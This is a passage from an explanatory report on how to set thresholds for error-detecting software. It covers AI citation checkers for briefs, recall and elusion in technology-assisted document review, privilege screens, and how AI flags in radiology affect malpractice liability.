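After the reading, a lenient checker is harder to justify. If only one citation in 1,000 is still wrong, GPT-5 would raise about 1,550 more false flags than Claude Code for each extra error it caught. Even at one minute each, checking those flags would cost about $7,750, more than the error's expected cost of $5,000. A lawyer should therefore use a lenient setting on the draft and a strict one on the finished brief. In either case, it is worth comparing every name and number against Westlaw or Lexis at the end, since few real cases will be missing from them.

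The threshold should also depend on the type of error, just as it differs between drug doses and clumsy wording in clinical notes. A wrong page number is unlikely to cost $10,000, and the software is bad at finding such errors, so those flags can go in a list for later review.

### Opposing counsel

A party that finds an opponent's invented citations can recover fees, as in Williams v. Honl, where the court noted that a detailed billing statement supported the request. Missing them can count against the party's lawyer. The court in Noland made its $10,000 sanction payable to itself because opposing counsel had not reported the invented material, and a federal appeals court said in 2026 that a similar failure "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". Black describes a New York appeals judge who told a lawyer that alerting the court to an opponent's false citations was "your responsibility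 also".

Still, most briefs probably contain no invented citations, and the client pays for the checking. On a brief with 60 correct citations, GPT-5 would raise about 24 false flags and Claude Code about four. At five minutes per flag, GPT-5's would take two hours to check and Claude Code's 20 minutes. It makes sense to start with a database lookup and a checker that raises few false flags, and to read in full the cases the opponent's argument depends on.

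After confirming one invented citation, a lawyer should rerun the whole brief on a lenient setting. In Flycatcher, 14 of 60 cases (23%) were invented, which is close to the rate in the Princeton benchmark. At that rate, GPT-5 on a lenient setting raises only about five false flags for each extra invention it catches. The lawyer should confirm each flag by hand before writing to the other side, because a false accusation would damage the lawyer's credibility. Barago recommends giving the court a detailed list of the suspected errors, or first asking the other side to correct them.

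### The judge

A judge who misses an invented case may base a decision on law that doesn't exist, and other courts may then rely on that decision. But a judge who acts on a false flag may order an honest lawyer to explain why the court should not impose sanctions. If the judge considers one such order as bad as missing nine invented citations, the cost rule justifies acting on a flag only when it is at least 90% likely to be correct. Neither agent came close to that precision on a careful brief, and both would probably flag something in almost every honest filing of ordinary length.

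Judges therefore need a higher threshold for accusing a lawyer of inventing a citation than for checking it. A law clerk can privately use a checker that flags citations fairly readily, because the clerk can dismiss a false flag without anyone else seeing it. Before the judge issues an order, a person should search for the case by name and number in a commercial database and check the docket of the court that supposedly decided it. If the suspected error is a misrepresented holding, the judge should read the opinion, because lawyers can reasonably disagree about what a case stands for.

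In their earlier article, Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could screen documents at or before filing. The person filing would see the flag first and could correct the citation or supply a copy of the case, so they could resolve a false flag in minutes without harm to their reputation. A court could then use a much lower threshold. Screening would work less well for someone without a lawyer who had cited a real but unpublished case and had no legal database subscription to prove it exists. The court should search Westlaw or Lexis for those citations itself before asking the person to do anything.

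## Document review in lawsuits: error rates that parties negotiate

Courts can accept a document review that misses a quarter of the relevant documents, although they expect every case cited in a brief to exist. The two sides often argue in advance about how to measure the miss rate.

In a US civil case, each side can request the other's documents on the matters in dispute. The producing party must find the documents that answer the request, which lawyers call responsive, and hand over all but the privileged ones, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a RAND survey in which review accounted for about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.

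The parties negotiate how many responsive documents the review may miss because their interests conflict. The producing party pays for the review and may prefer that damaging documents stay unfound. The requesting party pays little for a wider search and can't see what the other side discarded. Lawyers also overestimate how much their own searches find. In a 1985 experiment that Ahmadia and colleagues describe, experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the responsive documents, but they had found about 20%. A random sample of the discarded documents gives both sides an estimate of how many responsive documents were missed, which they can then negotiate over.

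Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 limits discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case. Under Rule 26(g), the lawyer who signs a response certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it complies with the rules. Neither provision requires perfection or sets an error rate.

### How the software ranks documents

Lawyers call this software technology-assisted review (TAR). In the older form, they label a training set, and the software learns from it to score the remaining documents. They compare its predictions with the labels on a separate set, retrain it until the two match well enough, and choose a cut-off score. Reviewers read only the documents that score above it.

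In the newer form, continuous learning, the software updates its ranking as reviewers work and usually next shows them the documents it ranks as most likely to be responsive. The cut-off is the point where reviewers stop, normally when few of the new documents are responsive.

With generative AI, lawyers describe what they want in a prompt, and a language model sorts each document into a category such as "responsive" or "marginal", so there are few possible thresholds. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, found only two usable cut-offs in Relativity's generative tool, aiR, depending on whether marginal documents count as responsive. To adjust the threshold further, lawyers have to rewrite the prompt, as Penda did with AI Consult.

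This software detects responsive documents rather than errors, but the same rates apply. Lawyers call the prevalence of responsive documents "richness" and the false omission rate "elusion".

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

In a case about alleged price-fixing by chicken producers, a court order spelled out how each party had to test its review. Magistrate Judge Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, set no cut-off. Each producing party could stop when it reasonably believed that it had found substantially all the responsive documents, and then had to follow these steps:

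1. Divide the collection into documents the review found responsive, documents a human reviewer rejected, and documents nobody read because of the software's ranking.
2. Draw random samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from the three groups.
3. Mix the samples and hide where each document came from. A lawyer who knows the case then decides which documents are responsive.
4. Scale up the results to estimate recall.
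5. Give the other side the estimate, a table of the results, and copies of any responsive documents that the review had missed, unless they are privileged.
6. Discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If the parties disagree, a special master (an expert appointed by the court) decides, and either side can ask the judge to review the decision.

The sample of 2,000 unread documents is an elusion test. A party that used only human reviewers had to run a similar check on 2,500 documents from the rejected group.

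Suppose a party has 500,000 documents and gets these results:

| | Documents | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found responsive | 10,000 | 450 of 500 | 9,000 |
| Rejected by a reviewer | 40,000 | 10 of 500 | 800 |
| Never read | 450,000 | 10 of 2,000 | 2,250 |

Estimated recall is 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 800 + 2,250), or about 75%. This is imprecise because each responsive document found in the unread sample represents 225 in the estimate. The 95% interval for missed documents in that group is about 1,100 to 4,100. Even if the 9,000 and 800 were exact, recall could be from 65% to 83%.

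According to the order, an estimate of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review. Depending on which documents it missed, a review can also be adequate with a lower estimate or inadequate with a higher one. Ten missed copies of a newsletter may not matter, but one missed email between competitors about prices could decide the case. The other side therefore receives the missed documents as well as the percentage.

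One weakness of the test is that the lawyer who judges the sample can work for the producing party and may even have taken part in the original review. Another is that the other side never sees the sampled documents that the lawyer rejects, so hiding the earlier decisions doesn't help if the lawyer takes a narrow view of what is responsive. Some courts have given the other side more access. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes a court-ordered process that let Uber review samples of plaintiffs' social media activity and dispute which items were responsive, partly because responsiveness was subjective.

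The order also assumes that the collection was complete, although keyword searches may already have removed documents from it. If the keywords kept 80% of the responsive documents and the later review found 75% of those, overall recall would be 60%, but the measured recall would be 75%.

### How low elusion can hide poor recall

An elusion test alone is simpler, because nobody has to sample the documents that the review found. It is also easy to misread. Suppose that software discards 70,000 of 100,000 documents and that 3% of the discarded ones are responsive. The review has then missed 2,100 documents, and recall depends on how many there were to find:

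| Responsive documents in the collection | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 27,900 | 2,100 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 7,900 | 2,100 | 79% |
| 5,000 | 2,900 | 2,100 | 58% |
| 3,000 | 900 | 2,100 | 30% |

If only 2% of the collection were responsive, a party could discard everything unread and report an elusion rate of 2%.

eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes the parties' agreement in *James v. Cerebras Systems*, which a California federal court entered as an order in July 2026. The parties expect elusion to be at most 3%, and they will disclose their prompts and report any change within three business days. On its own, the 3% ceiling guarantees little when responsive documents are rare. A ceiling of one quarter of the richness would be safer because it guarantees recall of at least 75% however many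 documents the software discards, provided that both rates are accurate.

The Cerebras parties also agreed on a sample size that gives a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. That takes about 2,400 documents under the usual cautious assumption of a 50% rate, but only 280 if the parties assume that elusion will be 3%. A protocol should therefore state the number of documents as well as the margin.

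Recall is also hard to measure when responsive documents are rare. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of a collection of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them responsive. Reviewers check 1,500 of the discarded documents and find ten responsive ones, an elusion rate of 0.67%. Estimated recall is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. The producing party could truthfully call the elusion rate low, while the requesting party could object, also truthfully, that the review may have missed more than half of the responsive documents.

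According to the law firm Sidley, the parties in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, and OpenAI proposed 95% with a margin of five. Under the same cautious assumption, the plaintiffs' proposal would require a sample of about 3,400 documents and OpenAI's about 385.

### What counts as enough

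Ahmadia and colleagues argue that the right level of recall depends on the stakes and on the cost of finding more documents. Parties often treat a review as complete at 75% or 80% recall, which the paper calls a misconception. Courts have mostly avoided setting a required level. In 2024, for example, the court handling sexual assault claims against Uber required disclosure of recall and richness but declined to specify a percentage for either.

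A recall target of 70–80% is less lenient than it seems, because reviewers often disagree about which documents are responsive. Cormack and Grossman reanalysed a test by the law firm Redgrave on 45,004 documents from an archive about the opioid industry. Contract lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that a senior expert judged responsive. If those lawyers made the final decisions, recall measured against the expert could not rise much above 65%, however good the software was. Even a single expert is inconsistent when judging the same documents twice. In an earlier study that Cormack and Grossman cite, the documents an expert marked both times made up 60–81% of those marked at least once.

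Redgrave had reported 88% recall for aiR and 64% for Relativity's older machine-learning tool. The comparison was unfair, because the older tool's figure counted only documents that the contract lawyers had also approved, while aiR's needed no human approval. Cormack and Grossman compared the two tools on equal terms:

| | aiR | Older tool |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides alone | 88% | 97% |
| Contract lawyers must also approve | 59.5% | 64% |

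The older tool's 97% isn't a practical alternative, because it comes from a cut-off that kept about three-quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman have a stake in the comparison, because they developed a rival method and found it as good as or better than both tools. The original figures are also imprecise, because the expert found only 73 responsive documents in a sample of 1,000.

Redgrave's two main results still show the kind of tradeoff the parties face. In that sample, aiR's process found 17 more responsive documents than the older process but also produced 87 more irrelevant ones, or about five for each extra responsive document. The requesting party has to read those irrelevant documents, and the producing party reveals material that the other side had no right to see. The two parties may therefore weigh the same false positive differently.

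### Who chooses the method

The producing party usually chooses how to review its documents. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the first US ruling to approve technology-assisted review (TAR), Judge Andrew Peck required a sound process with quality control. He also thought courts were unlikely to approve a stopping point until the parties had trained the software and could see where the relevant documents ran out. *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) tied the design of the process, including quality control, to proportionality. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), Peck refused to make the city use TAR instead of keyword searches, although he thought TAR was generally better.

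Courts are now applying the same approach to generative AI. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026), Peck, who has since left the bench, discusses the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. In that case, *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn narrowed its documents with 25 search strings and let the AI tool aiR decide which of the remaining ones were responsive. Human reviewers checked samples. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimate, the error rate and the number of people checking the AI's decisions.

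Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the plaintiffs' request for an elusion estimate in July 2026. Courts rarely let one party investigate how the other conducted its search, and the plaintiffs first had to show a specific deficiency. They had pointed only to the size of the target population, 204,444 documents. The requirement was difficult to meet because the estimate itself might have revealed a deficiency. The plaintiffs could have looked for other evidence, such as important terms missing from the search strings, and the judge left room for a more specific challenge to the strings.

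ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) contrasts this outcome with Cerebras, where the parties agreed to disclose nearly the same information that the LinkedIn plaintiffs failed to obtain. The protocol that the LinkedIn parties negotiated in 2023 required them to disclose only that they were using TAR. Beeler treated aiR as a form of TAR, so LinkedIn had already met that requirement. A requesting party that wants error rates should ask for them at the start of the case, when it still has something to offer in return. The Cerebras agreement also let the requesting party sample documents that keywords had removed before the AI review, which the Broiler Chicken test does not cover.

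### Privilege screens

Before a party hands over its responsive documents, it has to remove the privileged ones. A privilege screen is an error detector that flags privileged documents the party is about to disclose by mistake. Simple screens search for lawyers' names, law firms' email domains and words such as "privileged". A false flag wastes a lawyer's time on a document that isn't privileged, or keeps evidence from the other side if nobody checks the flag. A miss can give an opponent the client's legal advice and end the client's right to keep it confidential.

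Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), a party that discloses a privileged document in a federal case keeps the privilege if the disclosure was inadvertent, the party took reasonable steps to prevent it, and the party promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. In its note to the rule, the advisory committee wrote that a party that screens with advanced analytical software and linguistic tools may, depending on the circumstances, have taken reasonable steps to prevent disclosure. Courts can also consider the number of documents and the time available. Using good software can therefore help a party, but the party still has to show that its own screen was reasonable.

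In a case from August 2026, an investment group called Arena voluntarily gave federal prosecutors about 22,000 documents without testing its screen for privileged ones. The documents concerned Max McDermott, a borrower Arena was suing, and about 5,400 of them (24%) were privileged. Subramanian explains in *United States of America v. Max McDermott* that Arena's lawyers started with a good list of privilege terms, then told their vendor to clear any document that also contained one of seven other terms, such as "McDermott". They wanted to avoid withholding emails exchanged with the other side, but the rule also cleared thousands of emails between Arena and its own lawyers about McDermott.

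Arena could have limited the rule to the address fields of the emails. An overly broad rule usually does little harm when it flags documents for a lawyer to read. It is much more dangerous when it clears documents, because nobody reads the ones it wrongly clears.

One of Arena's lawyers had asked for a sample of 50 cleared documents. With 24% of the documents privileged, a random sample of 50 should contain about 12 privileged ones, and would contain none only about one time in a million. The sample was large enough to reveal this failure, but Arena offered no statement from the lawyer confirming that anyone had read the sample. Judge Subramanian ruled that Arena had failed to take reasonable steps and had lost its privilege in the documents.

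A sample of 50 would still have been too small to rule out a subtler problem. If a random sample contains no privileged documents, the party can be 95% confident that the true share is below about three divided by the sample size. For 50 documents, that limit is 6%, so Arena's production could still have contained about 1,300 privileged documents. McDermott's expert, Maura Grossman, who had been the special master in the Broiler Chicken case, considered a sample of 2,400 reasonable. At that size, the limit is about 0.13%, or 28 documents.

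Grossman told the court that privileged documents typically make up well below 1% of a production when the party samples properly. But a low percentage doesn't guarantee that a party keeps its privilege. Subramanian cites rulings in which parties lost it at rates of about 5%, 1.2% and even 0.3%, and he treats the percentage as evidence of how careful the party was. *Privilege Waived Because Pre-Production Measures Were Not Shown to Be Reasonable* (Berman, 2026) describes a case where the rate was about 2%. Wilson Aerospace had given Boeing privileged files from folders named "Lawsuit" and "Lawsuit Research", and it refused to reveal the search terms it had used to screen documents. The court noted that basic terms such as "attorney client" or "privilege" would have caught at least 82 of the documents.

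Judges were asking for tests of these screens before Rule 502 became law. Four months earlier, in *Victor Stanley, Inc. v. Creative Pipe, Inc.*, Magistrate Judge Grimm (2008) found that the defendants had lost any privilege in 165 documents. They had screened their searchable files with about 70 keywords and gave no evidence that they had sampled the results. Grimm wrote that the only prudent way to test a keyword search was to sample both the documents it flagged and those it cleared.

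### How clawback orders change the threshold

A clawback order lets a party recover a privileged document without losing the privilege. Under Rule 502(d), a federal court can make this protection binding in every other federal and state case. McGuireWoods' *The Strange History of Rule 502 and Selective Waivers* quotes the advisory committee's note, under which such an order can apply "irrespective of the care taken" by the disclosing party. A party with a suitable order may therefore avoid the argument about reasonable steps that Arena lost.

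Such an order lowers the cost of a miss and raises the sensible threshold. Suppose that reading a flagged document costs $2, and that disclosing a privileged document costs the client an average of $1,000 without an order and $100 with one. Under the cost rule, the threshold is a 0.2% chance of privilege without an order and about 2% with one.

Suppose a party has 10,000 documents that all fall between the two thresholds and have an average 1% chance of being privileged. Reading them would cost $20,000. Sending them out unread would disclose about 100 privileged documents, which would cost $10,000 with the order or $100,000 without it. The party should therefore read them only if it has no order.

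The averages are misleading for a few documents whose disclosure a clawback can't undo, because the other side's lawyers may already have read them. If a memo about the weakest point in the case would cost the client $50,000 even after the other side returned it, the threshold for such documents is 0.004%, which in practice means reading all of them. A party with a clawback order can use a higher threshold for routine business email but should keep the threshold very low for files from its legal department and senior executives.

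A court can enter one of these orders without the other side's consent. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, advises against limiting them to "inadvertent" disclosures. In *FTC v. Amazon* (2025), the plaintiffs argued that Amazon had intended to produce documents it later tried to recover, but the judge upheld Amazon's use of the order in that case, according to HaystackID's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

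A party also has to follow the order's terms to be protected by it. Wilson had a protective order with a clawback clause but didn't comply with it, so the court applied Rule 502(b). In Victor Stanley, the defendants asked the court to approve a clawback agreement, then withdrew the request because they expected to have time to read every document. Arena had only a standard sentence in its cover letter saying that accidental disclosure would not waive privilege, and that sentence did not prevent waiver.

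A clawback order also helps only after somebody notices the mistake. Boeing told Wilson about the privileged files within six days, but Arena learned of its error only after 14 months, when prosecutors told it that McDermott wanted to use some of the documents in another case. Reading a random sample of 2,400 documents before production would cost $4,800 at $2 each, so even a party with a clawback order has good reason to check a sample.

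## Missed scans before mock jurors: how thresholds affect malpractice liability

In the privilege cases, judges looked at what lawyers had checked before the mistake. Courts review a radiologist's work in a similar way when a patient sues for malpractice over a missed tumour or brain bleed. If the hospital used an AI detector, the record may include a flag that the radiologist rejected. Courts expect lawyers to read every case they cite, but under malpractice law a missed finding isn't always negligent. The patient has to prove that a reasonably careful radiologist would have found the abnormality and that finding it in time would have prevented harm.

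Most malpractice claims settle out of court, and those that reach trial take years, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) points out. Researchers have therefore used invented cases to test how an AI flag affects potential jurors.

### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, who also led the study of unread mammograms in San Francisco, ran the first of these experiments with Grayson Baird and other colleagues. They published it in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, they recruited ordinary people rather than radiologists. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 participants read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed lung cancer. Each person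 read one of five versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
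| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In both cases, mock jurors found the radiologist liable more often when the radiologist had rejected a correct AI flag than when the radiologist had worked without AI. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, they found the radiologist liable about as often as when there was no AI.

In the brain bleed case, the share of participants siding with the patient fell by 24 percentage points once they knew that half of the AI's flags were false, to a level not clearly different from the result without AI. In the cancer case it fell by less than six points. With roughly 130 people reading each version, a gap of less than about 12 points could easily be chance, so the evidence that disclosing error rates protects radiologists comes mainly from the brain bleed case. The researchers suggest that participants may have reacted to the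 severity of the outcomes, since the cancer patient died and the brain bleed patient survived with brain damage.

According to Brown University, Bernstein attributes the penalty to people tending to think of AI as magic and forgetting that it makes mistakes. That would explain the brain bleed results, but it fits the cancer case less well, since most participants there still blamed the radiologist after learning that the AI's flags were wrong half the time.

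The error rates in the experiment were realistic. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* examined a brain bleed detector used by a British teleradiology company. The software missed 14.3% of bleeds (16) and wrongly flagged 5.7% of scans without a bleed (69). Those figures imply that about 42% of its flags were false and about 1.4% of its negative results were wrong.

### Reading the scan twice

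In a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the researchers varied when the radiologist read the scan. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, in which a stroke patient had a brain bleed that AI flagged but the radiologist missed, and a clot-dissolving drug then made the bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result and missed the bleed both times.

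The experiment had 282 participants. Nearly 75% of those who read the first version found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those who read the second. The first figure is close to the 72.9% in the earlier experiment, which suggests that the penalty for rejecting a correct flag is real. The second is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI, so an independent first reading may remove most of the penalty.

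It also makes reading take longer, and Bernstein told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice has to weigh that time against the lower legal risk. The added time can be small if only flagged scans get a second look, as in the German PRAIM study, where alerts appeared only after the radiologist's first judgment. That design leaves a record of an independent first reading followed by a second look, although nobody has tested whether jurors would give a radiologist credit for it.

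A first reading without AI could also prevent some errors. Bernstein said in the same interview that a wrong AI result can lead radiologists to make mistakes they would not have made alone.

### From individual answers to verdicts

Participants in these experiments read a short account and answered a question about duty of care. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides, may see the scan, and have to discuss the case and agree on a verdict. They also have to decide whether an earlier diagnosis would have helped the patient, and how much money to award. A radiologist found to have breached the duty of care can still win if the jurors decide that an earlier diagnosis would not have helped.

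Discussion among jurors could make the effect of a flag larger or smaller. Suppose that 12 jurors start with the same views as the participants and the side with an initial majority usually wins. If each juror has a 72.9% chance of siding with the patient, at least seven of the 12 will do so about 92% of the time. If the chance is 48.8%, that falls to about 35%, so a 24-point gap between individuals becomes a 57-point gap between juries. But a competent defence lawyer would present the AI's error rates whenever they helped, which makes the 72.9% result less typical of a well-defended trial. The experiments also can't show how a flag affects settlements, where lawyers and insurers decide what a claim is worth.

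### How the threshold changes the evidence

The software's false discovery rate and false omission rate depend on the operating threshold and on how common bleeds are, but the participants heard these rates as if they were fixed at 50% and 1%.

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 head scans, of which 500 show a bleed. Radiologists working alone would miss 50 of the bleeds. When the AI flags one of those 50, the radiologist takes a second look and finds it half the time. Radiologists recognise every false flag as false. The AI has a sensitivity of 96% and a false-positive rate of 12% at the lenient threshold, and 80% and 2% at the strict one.

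| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged | 480 | 400 |
| False flags | 1,140 | 190 |
| False discovery rate | 70% | 32% |
| False omission rate | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Flags that radiologists reject | 1,164 | 210 |
| Rejected flags that were right | 24 | 20 |
| Bleeds missed without any flag | 2 | 10 |

The lenient threshold produces more than five times as many recorded disagreements between the radiologist and the AI. It also means that when radiologists miss a bleed, they have almost always rejected an AI flag for it. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* found a similar pattern with software that had 96% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of nearly 13%. The AI had flagged all 12 of the bleeds that the radiologists missed.

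In return, the lenient threshold lets a radiologist say in defence that seven in ten of the AI's flags are false. If the threshold is strict, the patient's lawyer can say that two in three flags are right, which makes rejecting one look careless. The experiment tested only a 50% rate of false flags, so nobody knows how much difference 70% or 32% would make to jurors.

The defence could cite a more relevant figure, the share of rejected flags that were false. This is 98% at the lenient threshold and 90% at the strict one. It is higher than the false discovery rate because radiologists accept most of the correct flags. The patient's lawyer could reply that many false flags are easy to dismiss. In the British audit, 21 of the 69 false flags came from scans blurred by movement, and such flags are weak evidence of whether it was reasonable to reject a flag on a clear scan.

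An average over all flags can also mislead in the radiologist's favour. Of the 1,030 flags that only the lenient threshold raises, 80 (8%) are correct, compared with 68% of the flags that both thresholds raise. Jurors should therefore hear the error rate for flags with scores close to that of the flag the radiologist rejected.

The rates also have to come from patients like the hospital's own. If only 1% of the scans showed a bleed, the strict threshold's false discovery rate would rise from 32% to 71%. In a vendor's test set where half the scans showed a bleed, the rate would be 2%. A patient's lawyer who quoted the vendor's rate would make the radiologist look far more careless than one who quoted the hospital's.

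A false omission rate of 1% is even easier to misunderstand because, like elusion in document review, it can be low even when the software misses many errors. In the British audit, only about 1.4% of the negative results were wrong, yet the software missed one bleed in seven. A radiologist whose defense relies on the AI not having flagged a bleed should expect the other side to quote the software's sensitivity.

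Even if jurors hear no error rates, they might find against radiologists less often overall once the hospital starts using AI, because there would be fewer misses to sue over. If every missed bleed in the example went to court and jurors decided as they did in the first experiment, radiologists would lose about 28 cases working alone, 18 to 19 with AI at the lenient threshold, and about 20 with AI at the strict one. At either threshold, AI reduces the number of lost cases as long as radiologists act on more than about 23% of the correct flags for bleeds they would otherwise have missed.

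The lenient threshold's small advantage depends on radiologists paying as much attention to its flags as to the strict threshold's. If the extra false flags reduced the share of those bleeds they respond to from 50% to below about 47%, they would have fewer losses with the strict threshold.

### Alert logs as evidence

A hospital that keeps a record of AI results may have to hand it over in a lawsuit. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store AI findings on the images in their archive. An expert witness can then show jurors a scan with a box around the bleed. This worsens an old problem with malpractice trials. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a specialist for missing something that jurors can see once someone has pointed it out. It also names hindsight bias as a major influence on such judgments.

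Other radiologists' performance can help correct for hindsight. In the emergency CT study by Järlevi and colleagues, a second radiologist found 16 of the 24 bleeds the first had missed, but missed the other eight. If two radiologists miss the same bleed without knowing what happened to the patient, it is harder to argue that any careful radiologist would have seen it.

If a log contains only the flag and the radiologist's decision, jurors have too little information to judge either. Hospitals should also record the score, the threshold, the software version, when the flag appeared and whether the radiologist had already read the scan. They should keep enough routine results to calculate error rates for that threshold. Deleting the records to avoid embarrassment is risky, because US courts can penalise a party that expects a lawsuit and destroys relevant evidence.

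Logs from silent tests can also cause problems for a hospital in court. In Nairobi, a patient died after AI Consult, running in shadow mode, logged red alerts that clinicians could not see. A jury should not blame a clinician for missing those alerts, but the hospital would still have to explain why nobody was watching the log for emergencies.

### The clinician's standard of care

Even when software flags a scan, the basic test of negligence is what a reasonably careful doctor in the same specialty would have done. A doctor can properly reject a flag after looking at the scan again. It is harder to defend a doctor who dismissed the flag without looking, or who ordered a treatment because the software suggested it, without anyone checking whether it suited the patient.

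Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an article in which Nicholson Price and colleagues argue that current law makes AI safest for doctors when they use it to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. Using an error detector this way would waste much of its value, because its purpose is to make doctors reconsider.

Following AI advice may protect doctors more than this implies. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged doctors who had accepted or rejected AI treatment advice. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to use a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from a lawsuit than many people think. The experiment tested treatment choices rather than missed abnormalities, but like the radiology experiments,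 it suggests that jurors may not judge doctors more harshly for agreeing with AI.

Courts mostly judge doctors by what their profession considers acceptable. A well-known exception is the Washington Supreme Court's 1974 ruling in *Helling v. Carey*. Eye specialists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 people of that age had it. The court still found the doctors negligent, because the test was cheap and harmless and the disease could cause blindness. The ruling in effect set a testing threshold that required doctors to accept about 25,000 unnecessary tests to find one more case. Other courts have rarely followed it, but it shows that a threshold the whole profession uses may not always be a defence.

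Experts told Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, that few precedents address how AI affects malpractice in a field like radiology. No well-known ruling decides how sensitive an AI detector must be, or how many false flags justify ignoring one.

### The hospital's choices

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. It can also be liable for its own conduct, and using an AI detector involves decisions that no individual doctor controls. The hospital chooses the product, may set the threshold, decides which alerts interrupt people, and is often the only party with the data to notice that performance has changed. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 that some liability should fall on hospital systems that buy and implement AI poorly.

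Silencing alerts is probably the riskiest of these decisions. Suppose a hospital raises its sepsis threshold, and a patient dies whose score would have triggered an alert at the old setting. The patient's family can identify the exact decision that removed the warning. The hospital's best defence is evidence, collected before the change, that staff were ignoring the alerts and would respond better to fewer of them. Its defence would be weaker if it had muted repeat alerts without testing the rule first.

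Leaving a threshold alone can also be negligent if the hospital knows it no longer works. If a breast screening service learned that its software was missing a third of cancers on one type of scanner, it would need to change the threshold, stop using the software on that scanner, or have a good reason for doing neither. Monitoring creates a record that a patient's lawyer can use, but a hospital that doesn't monitor can't show that its threshold was reasonable.

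Negligence law has its own version of the cost rule. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. A hospital could use that reasoning to defend a threshold, but only if it had recorded how many false flags it would accept to catch one more error. Some jurors may dislike seeing a missed cancer weighed against reading time, but without that record the hospital would have to defend a threshold it could not explain.

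### The manufacturer and the Sampson case

A 2023 ruling by the Alabama Supreme Court, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, shows how a software company can avoid one kind of claim and still face another. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart screening after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic tested him and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal" using built-in rules. It labelled his heart ultrasound "normal". His mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him in September 2015 that he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an irregular heartbeat caused by a different inherited heart condition.

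His widow's negligence claim against HeartWise failed. The licence left final decisions about patient care to the clinic, and the court held that diagnosis was the doctors' job. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of its software's rules, but the widow neither alleged nor had evidence of errors in either. Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic for using the programme on a man of 29 when it was meant for people in their 50s.

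The court therefore did not decide whether the cut-off between normal and abnormal was negligently set. It treated accurate rules as HeartWise's responsibility, so a future plaintiff might succeed with evidence that a company's threshold was wrong.

The court also revived the widow's fraud claim over HeartWise's marketing, because a jury could find that the marketing had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) mentions only that the licence protected the developer. A vendor that advertises a comprehensive check but relies on a contract that leaves the decisions to doctors may face the same problem as HeartWise. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors on procedural grounds, because the trial court had ruled on them without being asked.

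A patient can also sue over a defective design or an inadequate warning. In many US states, a design claim requires a reasonable alternative design. Cohen told Medical Brief that this could be hard to propose for an AI product, and that patients may struggle to get information about how it works. A threshold should be easier to challenge than the model, because the alternative is the same software at another setting. If the software logged the patient's score, an expert can say whether a lower threshold would have flagged the scan. The manufacturer can respond by showing how many false flags the lower threshold would have raised in other patients.

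A failure-to-warn claim would focus on what the manufacturer knew and told its customers, such as whether it disclosed that sensitivity was much lower on some scanners. Manufacturers of medical products usually meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor rather than the patient. This gives manufacturers a reason to disclose error rates at the default threshold and hospitals a reason to read them.

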